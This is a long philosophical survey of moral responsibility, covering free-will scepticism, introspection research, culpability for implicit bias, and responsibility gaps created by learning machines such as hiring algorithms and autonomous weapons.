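2. So to be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences or ideals.
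5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for having P1, so she must have chosen P1.
6. To choose P1 she needed earlier principles, P2, and to be truly responsible for those she must have chosen them too, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson grants that people can change themselves, but he argues that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on how they already are. He reports that in fifteen years of teaching only two students rejected the argument, both of them religious.

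The usual reply is that step 2 is mistaken, because a person can be responsible for what she does without having made her own character, as Hobart had argued. On this view, the argument makes responsibility depend on an impossible kind of self-creation, which no one should have wanted.

Galen Strawson accepts that people can use the word "responsible" in this way. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that God could justly punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with bliss in heaven. He thinks most people have this kind in mind. He says they feel they have it when, for example, they stand outside a shop with their last ten-pound note, someone shakes a charity tin at them, and what they do next seems entirely up to them.

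Strawson may be right that nobody could deserve hell, but resenting a friend's broken promise is a much milder response, and it isn't obvious that it needs such a strong foundation. He also claims that it is ultimately as just to punish people for the colour of their hair as for what they do. He ignores a difference that is central to the theories of Wolf, Fischer and Ravizza: people can refrain from doing something because they see reasons not to, whereas their natural hair colour doesn't depend on the reasons they see.

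### Kane on torn decisions

Robert Kane, a libertarian, accepts that people must be ultimately responsible for their characters, and thinks they can be if determinism is false. Campbell had held that people have a self that is separate from their character and can decide against it. Galen Strawson answered that this self's decisions must also result from the way it is. Kane wanted an account that fits ordinary science better, and looked for free will in decisions where a person's motives conflict.

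In one of Kane's examples, a businesswoman is on her way to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She feels she ought to stop and help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that real indeterminism in her brain accompanies this conflict, so that nothing settles in advance which she will do. She is trying to do both, so whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she had. Kane thinks that people partly form their own characters through such decisions. If she stops, she becomes a little more the kind of person who helps. Later she may help someone without any struggle, because of the character she now has, and still be ultimately responsible for doing so.

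Russell and Deery (2012), in *The Philosophy of Free Will*, describe the traditional complaint that libertarians must choose between chance and obscure metaphysics. Kane avoids the obscure metaphysics, so his critics concentrate on chance. Two possible worlds could be exactly the same up to the moment of decision, yet the businesswoman stops in one and walks on in the other. Nothing about her before that moment explains the difference, because she was the same in both worlds. It looks as if she was lucky in one and unlucky in the other. Galen Strawson asks how indeterminism can help make someone responsible for the result of an effort when the effort comes from a character she already had.

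Kane replies that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. If an angry man brings his arm down on a glass table, and whether the glass breaks is a matter of chance, he is still responsible if it does, because he was trying to break it. This is a good answer to the claim that an undetermined act can't belong to the agent. But the man was trying to do only one thing, while the businesswoman was trying to do two and had no further control over which effort succeeded. She seems to have no more control than if her stronger motive had simply won.

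A view like Kane's also creates a practical problem for punishment. Strawson argues that nobody can find out whether determinism is false. If he is right, then on such a view we send people to prison without being able to know whether anyone has ever been responsible.

### Quarantine in place of punishment

Russell and Deery say that very few philosophers have accepted the sceptical conclusion, partly because it seems impossible to live with. Pereboom thinks we could live with it fairly well. He believes that neither determinism nor the kind of chance Kane relies on would give anyone basic desert. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), he proposed another way to deal with dangerous offenders, which Gregg Caruso has developed with him.

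A state may isolate someone with a deadly infectious disease even though she isn't to blame for catching it. The right to protect people from harm justifies this, and Pereboom and Caruso argue that it also justifies detaining a dangerous offender who doesn't deserve to suffer. The comparison with quarantine also implies limits on detention. Doctors may not make a quarantined patient more miserable than safety requires, and they should try to cure her so that she can go home. Likewise, the state should use the least restrictive measure that protects the public, treat detainees decently, help them to change and release them when they are no longer dangerous. Caruso adds that governments should tackle causes of crime such as poverty, abuse and untreated mental illness, just as public health authorities put much of their effort into preventing disease.

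Unlike the older forward-looking accounts, the model gives no reason to frame an innocent person, since she threatens nobody.

Saul Smilansky argued in 2011 that the model would be ruinous in practice. If detainees don't deserve to lose their freedom, he said, the state must compensate them by making prisons something like luxury hotels, which he called "funishment". He argued that this would be very expensive and deter nobody, so crime would rise and the state would have to detain even more people. Pereboom and Caruso can reply that we think the state owes quarantined patients decent conditions and no unnecessary harm, but not luxury. This seems right, though decent conditions might still deter fewer people than harsh ones.

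Another objection is that the state could detain people who haven't done anything yet, just as doctors may isolate a carrier before she infects anyone. Pereboom and Caruso accept that detention could be justified if someone were almost certain to kill, but argue that it would hardly ever be justified in practice, because predictions of violence are unreliable and liberty matters a great deal. This argument gets weaker as predictions improve, whereas a believer in desert can say that it is always unjust to punish someone who has committed no crime.

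The model also separates how the state treats an offender from how badly he acted. If a man murders a relative for an inheritance and will certainly never kill again, he poses no danger, so there would be little reason to detain him. Deterring other murderers might be a reason, but Pereboom is wary of using one person to influence others. Many people would think that letting the man go fails to take his victim seriously.

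Some critics think it is insulting to treat offenders as carriers of a disease, because it means permanently taking what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude towards them. Pereboom answers that we have to give up only basic desert. An offender would still be answerable in Smith's sense. A good rehabilitation programme would appeal to his ability to understand why he was wrong, and so would treat him with more respect than many prisons now do.

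## Responsibility for acts whose causes the agent does not know, since 1977

Since 1977 psychologists have tested how easily people are mistaken about why they acted, and philosophers have disagreed about whether such mistakes excuse them. The hiring manager, for example, is wrong about why she turned the applicant down. Pereboom's Plum, by contrast, knows that he kills White for selfish reasons, whatever made him selfish.

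### Stockings, detergents and photographs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

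In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs raised the share of answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

People also reported influences that had made no difference. Students read a disturbing scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had added to the scene's emotional impact, but those who read the scene without it were just as moved.

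Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what causes their judgments and choices but guess, using shared ideas about what usually causes what. These guesses are often right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, but an onlooker with the same ideas could make them too.

The stocking study is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their subjects at predicting which influences would matter. Also, a shopper who felt all four pairs and chose the last because it seemed softest would be reporting her reason correctly if she cited its softness, even if its position had made it seem softest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with the causes of that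 process. The manager may be like this shopper. If the applicant's race made his experience look thin, then "too little experience" was her reason and she was ignorant only of what caused that impression, though he would still have lost the job because of his race.

The stocking study can't show which shoppers were wrong, because some of them would have picked the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

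People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when the faces were dissimilar and people could take as long as they liked, they noticed no more than 27%. Their explanations of the swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice. For example, one person praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

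The same laboratory later swapped jams and teas, and people noticed at most a third of the swaps. These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, so the manager's sincerity is weak evidence that her explanation is true. They don't show that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false.

### When people do know why they chose

Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In some, each person made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

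The reported and actual weights matched closely for homes, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match), and less closely in a similar study of films, with an average of 0.57. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes study had expected 0.44. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features into a decision. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

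Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights from the choices. These observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people have no better access to their own decisions than an onlooker has.

However, the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They had also listed every feature that could matter, and none was embarrassing. The manager might do well on such a test. She could probably say how much weight she gives to experience, references and qualifications, and still not notice that race affects how she reads all three.

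### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) seemed to show that people become aware of their decisions too late to make them consciously. Five students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements.

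In series of 40 movements that the students described as spontaneous, the build-up of brain activity began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to do it. Because the reported urge still came before the movement, they thought the person had time to veto the movement.

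Libet's result has had more influence than a study of five students justifies. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants, but only six of the studies measured the gap between the build-up of brain activity and the urge to move. The average gap was 479 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 344 to 614. The build-up therefore seems to come before the urge, as in the original experiment, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The reported time of the urge may also depend on the procedure. In some experiments, people who timed their urges first put the urge and their awareness of moving at about the same time, both shortly before the actual movement. Only people who had first timed their awareness of moving gave answers like those of Libet's students.

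Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, questioned whether the build-up of brain activity before a movement reflects a decision. Brain activity drifts up and down all the time. They proposed that when people have no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when this drift happens to cross a threshold. Similarly, if a kiosk opened whenever the temperature reached 30 degrees, the average of the temperatures recorded before each opening would rise steadily, even though nothing was preparing to open the kiosk. On their account, Libet would have found a rise for the same reason, because he averaged the activity before each movement.

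Schurger and colleagues tested this on 16 people, who repeated Libet's task but sometimes heard a click that meant "move now". People couldn't prepare for the clicks, but their fastest responses followed a build-up that had begun well before the click. On this model, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge. Schurger and colleagues therefore called Libet's conclusion unfounded, though they said they hadn't proved their own explanation. According to *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, the evidence for it is still only indirect.

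Libet's experiment has little bearing on the manager's case, whichever explanation is right. His students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, and *The performance of mind* points out that they had already consciously decided to move at some point. The manager had reasons for her decision and plenty of time to make it. Her problem is that she never became aware of one influence on it, even afterwards.

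### Levy on why awareness matters

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argued that people are directly responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. On his account, these facts must be guiding what they do and be easy to bring to mind, but people needn't be thinking about them.

Levy based this on a theory of what consciousness does. He argued that when people are conscious of something, many otherwise separate mental processes can use the information, so people can check it against their other beliefs and concerns. One of his cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his in-laws' house, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. Parks was apparently sleepwalking, and a jury acquitted him. He could drive a car and use a weapon, but he couldn't weigh what he was doing against his affection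 for the people he was attacking.

The manager's case is similar on a much smaller scale. If she had noticed that race was affecting her decision, her belief in equal treatment would have counted against that influence. She didn't notice, so she couldn't use that belief to correct her decision. Levy's view implies that she isn't directly responsible for discriminating, although she may be responsible for what she knew she was doing, such as disappointing an applicant.

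Levy holds that awareness of the relevant facts is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 2011 that even people who knowingly act against their own judgment are not blameworthy.

Many philosophers reject the awareness condition, pointing out that people often fail to notice things because they don't care about them. If a man never notices that his wife is exhausted, she may blame him for not noticing.

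### Huckleberry Finn and the judgments behind attitudes

The debate about knowledge and responsibility has mostly been about blame, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* observes. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly used a case of praise from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, but he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner and decides to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and thinks he has been weak.

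Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he acts for a good reason, even though he is wrong about morality and about himself. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and this moves him to help, though he wouldn't call it a moral reason. Someone might object that Huck merely feels sorry for Jim and is lucky that his feelings lead him to do the right thing. Arpaly answers that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right.

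If people can deserve credit for acting on good reasons they don't recognise, it seems they can also deserve blame for acting on bad ones. Arpaly holds that people are blameworthy when their acts show ill will or too little concern for what matters morally. The manager would therefore be to blame if race influenced her because she cares less about some people than about others.

Huck isn't a counterexample to Levy, though, because he is conscious of the facts that make helping Jim right. He knows that Jim is his friend and that Jim badly wants to be free. He lacks only the belief that helping him is right. The manager has sound moral beliefs but is unaware of the crucial fact. One can therefore praise Huck and excuse the manager without contradiction.

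Angela Smith holds that people are answerable even for judgments they don't know they have made, which gives a more direct reason to hold the manager responsible. Her article *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) starts with the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend may be hurt, because people tend to remember what they think is important. T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Unlike hunger, fear normally depends on a judgment about reasons, since it should fade when someone learns that a dog they fear is harmless.

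Their view covers the manager only if her bias reflects a judgment, such as that the applicant counts for less. Her bias might instead be a mere association, like the one between "salt" and "pepper". An association can survive any amount of contrary evidence, and asking someone to justify it makes little sense. Levy has argued that implicit attitudes fall between judgments and associations, because they respond to some evidence but less consistently than beliefs do. Smith's view may therefore fit some biased people better than others.

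The disagreement is also partly about what blame involves. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon says that to blame someone is to see that her attitudes have damaged her relationship with others, and to change one's own attitude to her accordingly. A colleague who found out about the rejection might stop trusting the manager's opinion of applicants. That could be reasonable even if the manager had no idea what she was doing. A fine or a dismissal would be much harder to justify on the same basis, and Levy's condition looks most plausible for these harsher responses.

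### Doris on values and conversation

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), John Doris took the experiments more seriously than most philosophers had, but his conclusion was less pessimistic than one might expect. He calls an influence on behaviour, such as the position of the stockings, a *defeater* if the person wouldn't accept it as a reason for what she did. If responsible action requires people to know accurately why they act, and they can rarely rule out defeaters, then we are rarely entitled to hold anyone responsible.

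Doris rejects the requirement of accurate self-knowledge. He thinks people exercise agency when what they do expresses their values, roughly the things they are committed to over time and would use to justify their plans. A woman who has worked for years to support her children expresses her values, even if she is very bad at explaining particular decisions.

Doris also thinks that false explanations can be useful. Suppose a man takes a teaching job mainly because the interviewer was charming, but tells his friends that he loves teaching. They take him at his word and ask about his pupils, so he starts to prepare his lessons carefully. His explanation was false when he gave it, but it helped produce a life that fits it. Doris thinks people work out who they are largely by explaining themselves to others who can question or encourage them.

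On this account, the manager is responsible for discriminating only if doing so expressed her values. If she has long been committed to equal treatment and acts on it elsewhere, this rejection probably didn't express them. If she has rejected similar applicants for years, her conduct is evidence that she values something else, even if she says otherwise.

Conversation could also make her more responsible in future. If she says she wants experienced people, a colleague can point out that she recently hired a white applicant with less experience. She then has to apply that standard fairly or admit that she doesn't hold it. This works only if somebody is willing to challenge her. If her colleagues share the bias, talking to them may just make her more confident.

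### Blame for being ignorant

Ignorance may not excuse people who are at fault for it. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) gives the standard example. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. He didn't know the danger because he hadn't read a recent article in his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a *benighting act*, a failure that leaves someone ignorant later.

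In philosophy, *tracing* means holding someone responsible for a later act because of an earlier one. For example, people blame a drunk driver because he started drinking, even if he was later too drunk to know what he was doing. How much blame carries over is less clear. Suppose another doctor skipped the same article but never treated a premature baby. He was exactly as careless as the first doctor, so it seems odd to blame him much less. Smith therefore asked whether the first doctor is to blame for the injury itself, or only for not reading the article.

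Tracing also requires an earlier act whose effects the person could have foreseen. Manuel Vargas imagined Jeff, who at fifteen makes himself into a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees very rudely without noticing how rude he is. People would blame him, but a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen the layoffs or how he would handle them. Racial biases are even harder to trace, since most people presumably absorb them without performing any benighting act.

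Gideon Rosen used tracing to argue for a sweeping scepticism about blame in two articles from 2003 and 2004. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission for which she is to blame, such as failing to look into the matter.
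3. If she didn't realise that the earlier failure was wrong, the first two steps apply to it as well.
4. So blame must always start with something she did while knowing that it was wrong.
5. We can hardly ever tell whether someone really knew this at the time.
6. So we are hardly ever entitled to be confident that anyone is to blame.

The fifth step is less strange than it looks, because people who do wrong often persuade themselves that it is all right just this once. An observer cannot tell whether someone has briefly changed her mind or knows she is doing wrong, and she may not be sure herself.

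Rosen applies the argument to ignorance of morality as well as ignorance of facts. He gives the example of a Hittite lord who owns slaves in a society where nobody doubts that this is permissible. The lord may have thought about right and wrong as carefully as anyone around him. If so, Rosen says, it would be unfair to blame him for keeping slaves, however terrible slavery is. Unlike Galen Strawson's regress, this argument doesn't assume that people must have created their own characters to be responsible for what they do.

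The second step is the easiest to resist. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts two views about when people are to blame for their ignorance. *Volitionists* say they are to blame only if they were aware that they ought to inform themselves better. *Attributionists* say it is enough that their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Arpaly's example of Solomon supports the second view. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women can't think abstractly, because he has never met one who studied anything abstract. At university, many of his fellow students are brilliant women. If he still holds the belief there, it starts to look like contempt, even if it never occurs to him that he ought to reconsider it.

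George Sher argued in *Who Knew?* (2009) that people can be to blame even when they care a great deal about what they harm. In his best-known case, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school, expecting to be quick. A long mix-up at the school makes her forget the dog, and when she returns it is unconscious. She loves the dog and never knowingly does wrong, but most people would still think her at fault. On Sher's account, she is responsible because her lapse fell below a standard that applied to her, given what she knew, and resulted from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

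Sher's theory fits how people talk about negligence much better than Rosen's does. But it is hard to see why the source of a lapse should make blame fair. Alessandra's memory works as it does partly because of how her mind is built, and she noticed nothing that would have prompted her to try harder. A defender of Sher can say that she was capable of remembering, as she does on other days. Rosen would reply that this capacity was no use to her unless something prompted her to use it.

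### Implicit bias and three managers

Psychologists use the term *implicit bias* for a tendency to treat members of some group better or worse without intending to, and often without endorsing it. They usually measure it by timing people as they sort words and faces into categories. Adam Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict their own results on such tests quite well, so people may be less ignorant of these tendencies than the name suggests. But the results are only weakly related to how individuals behave. A manager who accepted that she was probably biased still wouldn't know whether bias had affected a particular decision.

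A manager can take precautions against a bias she doesn't know she has. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess men and women for jobs such as police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had. When they had to choose the criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

Whether she is to blame may therefore depend on what she knew about her need for precautions. Suppose three managers each reject an applicant because of his race, and none of them realises it:

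- The first knew that she ought to fix her criteria in advance, and skipped it to save time.
- The second has rejected nearly every black applicant for ten years, and it has never occurred to her to ask why.
- The third is new to the job and has had no reason to suspect herself of bias.

| View | Skipped the check | Never wondered | Had no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Rosen | May be to blame for skipping it, and so for the result | Excused, unless she once knowingly avoided the question | Excused |
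| Sher | To blame | To blame, if her own attitudes and traits explain why she never wondered | Excused |
| Arpaly | To blame, if she cared too little about fairness | Probably to blame, since ignoring so much evidence suggests indifference | To blame only if the bias itself shows ill will or indifference |
| Angela Smith and Scanlon | Answerable, if the bias reflects a judgment | Answerable, on the same condition | Answerable, on the same condition |
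| Doris | Responsible, if the decision expressed her values | Probably responsible, given ten years of similar decisions | Probably not responsible |

These philosophers disagree most about the second manager. Levy and Rosen have to treat her lack of curiosity as an excuse, which gives people a reason not to examine themselves. This is a serious problem for their view, because she had the evidence and could have acted on it at any time. It seems fairer to blame her for not looking, but less than if she had known what she would find.

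The third manager is harder to blame, but her applicant has lost just as much. He can reasonably ask her to explain and reconsider the decision, whether or not she deserves punishment. If he shows her the evidence and she refuses to consider it, she cannot plead ignorance next time.

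## Learning machines and the responsibility gap, since 1997

Since 1997 philosophers have asked who is to blame when a computer does harm that nobody intended. Daniel Dennett published an essay that year about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew. He thought a machine could in principle be to blame for a killing if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. HAL seems to have these, but no real computer at the time came close to having them.

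In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a less demanding standard for moral agency, which a program meets if it acts and adapts without direct human control and can do good or harm. They called such programs accountable but not responsible, meaning roughly that a program can be the source of a harm, which gives people a reason to correct, disconnect or delete it, even though it doesn't deserve blame.

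Andreas Matthias argued in the same year that the people who made and used the machine often don't deserve blame for what it does, even if the machine doesn't deserve it either.

### Matthias's argument

Suppose the hiring manager's firm replaces her with a program. The program learned from thousands of the firm's past decisions how to score applicants, and it keeps adjusting itself as new decisions come in. It gives a well-qualified applicant a low score because of his race, and the firm turns him down. Nobody programmed it to do this, and its developers didn't know it would.

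In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines create a new kind of situation, in which a machine causes a harm that calls for someone to be responsible, and nobody is. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict how it will behave.
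3. A learning machine changes as it runs, so its makers and operators can't predict how it will behave.
4. So they don't have enough control, and they aren't responsible for what it does.
5. The machine isn't responsible either.
6. So when a learning machine does a harm that someone should be responsible for, nobody is.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual helps to settle who is responsible. When a driver hits someone, people hold the driver responsible if the brakes worked as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if they failed. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour next month depends on what happens to it in the meantime. Matthias didn't think society could give up these machines, because many tasks are too complicated for a machine with a fixed program.

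Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, Sparrow thought it would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they built the weapon to make its own choices. He says that armies could insist on blaming the officer who sent the weapon, but they would then sometimes blame officers for acts the officers had no control over. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Nobody can punish the machine, so Sparrow thought it can't be responsible either. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

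In 2016 Danaher added a "retribution gap". When someone suffers a serious harm, people want to punish whoever deserves it. If a robot caused the harm, perhaps nobody does, and people may look for a scapegoat. A sceptic like Pereboom would see nothing new in this. The retribution gap is a special problem only for people who believe in basic desert, or who worry about what a frustrated public might do.

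### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Matthias was right that nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do. But people are often to blame for harms that they couldn't have predicted in detail. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. Likewise, a developer who trains a program on a firm's past decisions can't know which applicants it will mark down, but she can easily foresee that it may copy any bias in those decisions. She could test for this by giving it pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's race. If she doesn't, she meets the "should have known" part of the epistemic condition.

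The second step of the argument is also too strict, because people can control a thing they can't predict by limiting what it can do. The owner of a bad-tempered dog doesn't know when it will try to bite, but she can keep it on a lead. A firm can require a person to read the file before anyone rejects an applicant, and it can stop using the program when complaints come in.

Somebody also chose to release the program. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson have argued that people who deploy a system they know to be unpredictable are responsible for the harm it does, since they could have declined to use it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, report the usual reply that refusing gets harder to defend as these systems become more useful and, on the whole, safer. This may show that releasing the system was the right decision, but people still made that decision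 and can be asked to defend it.

A developer who did everything she reasonably could is a harder case. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared such cases to the occasional collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for the collapse. They thought people should accept the same of robots, provided engineers make the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers and philosophers still disagree about what it means for AI.

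Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that armies might also avoid Sparrow's conclusion if a person of high enough standing accepted "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. This would give victims someone to hold to account and give that person a strong motive to be careful. But agreeing to take a punishment doesn't make anyone deserve it, just as a mother who offered to serve her son's prison sentence would be no guiltier for offering.

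### Indirect blame and control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue in *Artificial agents* (2024) that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human being can be blamed for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and there is no gap.

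This argument succeeds against their definition, but not against a weaker one. Just as a village can need a doctor and not have one, the applicant and the public may have good reasons to want someone to be responsible for the rejection, even if nobody is.

Their explanation of why people see gaps is more persuasive. Sometimes a harm is an accident, and blame isn't fitting. In other cases, people overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a machine's operators, who take part directly in what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A self-driving car has no operator, but if it crashes because its engineers were negligent, they are to blame. A company that uses a machine to escape blame is also to blame, because it planned this.

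They also reject Sparrow's comparison with a human soldier. Even if a person would be guilty of a war crime for an act, it doesn't follow that blame is fitting when a machine does the same thing. They think a machine that can't grasp moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when one breaks something.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about *control gaps*. They take moral control to be the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza require of a responsible person. A machine may lack this ability and still behave as if it had it. A control gap exists when a machine's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate.

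They explain how much control is enough by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her does not, however terrible the result. A machine has a control gap if it exposes people to more risk than is acceptable for a machine of its type, and this limit may be stricter than the one for people. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap. They could do so through safety engineering, human supervision or social controls such as regulation, or perhaps one day by building machines that are moral agents themselves.

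On this account, the developer of the hiring program fails in her duty if she releases it with an unacceptable risk of discrimination, even if it never harms anyone. This change of subject is useful because she can use it to decide what to do before there is a victim. But the account depends heavily on how much risk is acceptable, and an applicant may set the limit much lower than the firm does.

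### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system |
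| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A private contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A technology manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy isn't her concern |

(By "accountability" they mean a duty to explain oneself, which is closer to what Angela Smith calls answerability.)

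Matthias's argument concerns only the first of these, and machine learning is only one cause of the others. Caseworkers in public agencies once had a good deal of discretion and met the people they made decisions about. When an agency automates its decisions, much of this discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens never meet and who may work for an outside company. This can happen even if the software follows fixed rules and learns nothing. Companies may also keep the workings of their software secret to protect it from competitors.

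A remedy for one gap may therefore do little for the others. If engineers made the hiring program's scores easy to explain, the firm could tell the applicant why he got a low one. But this wouldn't make a developer care about discrimination if she thought preventing it was somebody else's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing whole systems, including the people in them, so that they respond to the relevant human reasons and match what people can do.

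### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI does harm, too many people are responsible, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to say that this was bad luck and nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and couldn't have stopped in time.

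Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She is answerable even if she did everything the obligation required. Smith and Shoemaker, by contrast, think that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and Shoemaker says that the lorry driver isn't answerable for the accident.

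Kiener argues that many people are answerable for an AI system's harms. In one case, Carol designs a self-driving car's software, which wrongly classifies a brief gap in fog as a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan must both answer for it. So must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. But someone whose work made no difference to what happened is not answerable. For example, if Dan's settings cause a crash, Carol doesn't have to answer for a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash a moment later.

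This creates a practical dilemma, because nobody has time to question everyone, and picking one person would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitable could volunteer. Unlike an officer with a blank check, the volunteer would already be answerable, and volunteering would only make it fair for others to turn to her first.

Matthias could accept all this and say that there is still nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if victims can demand an answer from everyone involved, people who believe in responsibility gaps must explain why someone must also be to blame. His reply seems right when everybody was careful. If a firm cut its testing to save money, the victims will want more than an explanation, but then someone at the firm is at fault, and Kiener agrees that blame may be appropriate.

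### Vallor and Vierkant on vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant think knowledge and control are a distraction, because people often lack them too. If poor self-knowledge and weak control were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be gaps throughout ordinary life, yet people go on holding each other responsible.

They justify this using the forward-looking accounts of Vargas and McGeer. They compare being a responsible agent to mountain biking, a skill that needs constant practice, and contrast it with a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance. Someone who can't see her own motives can still become a more responsible agent through other people's reactions, provided she is able to improve.

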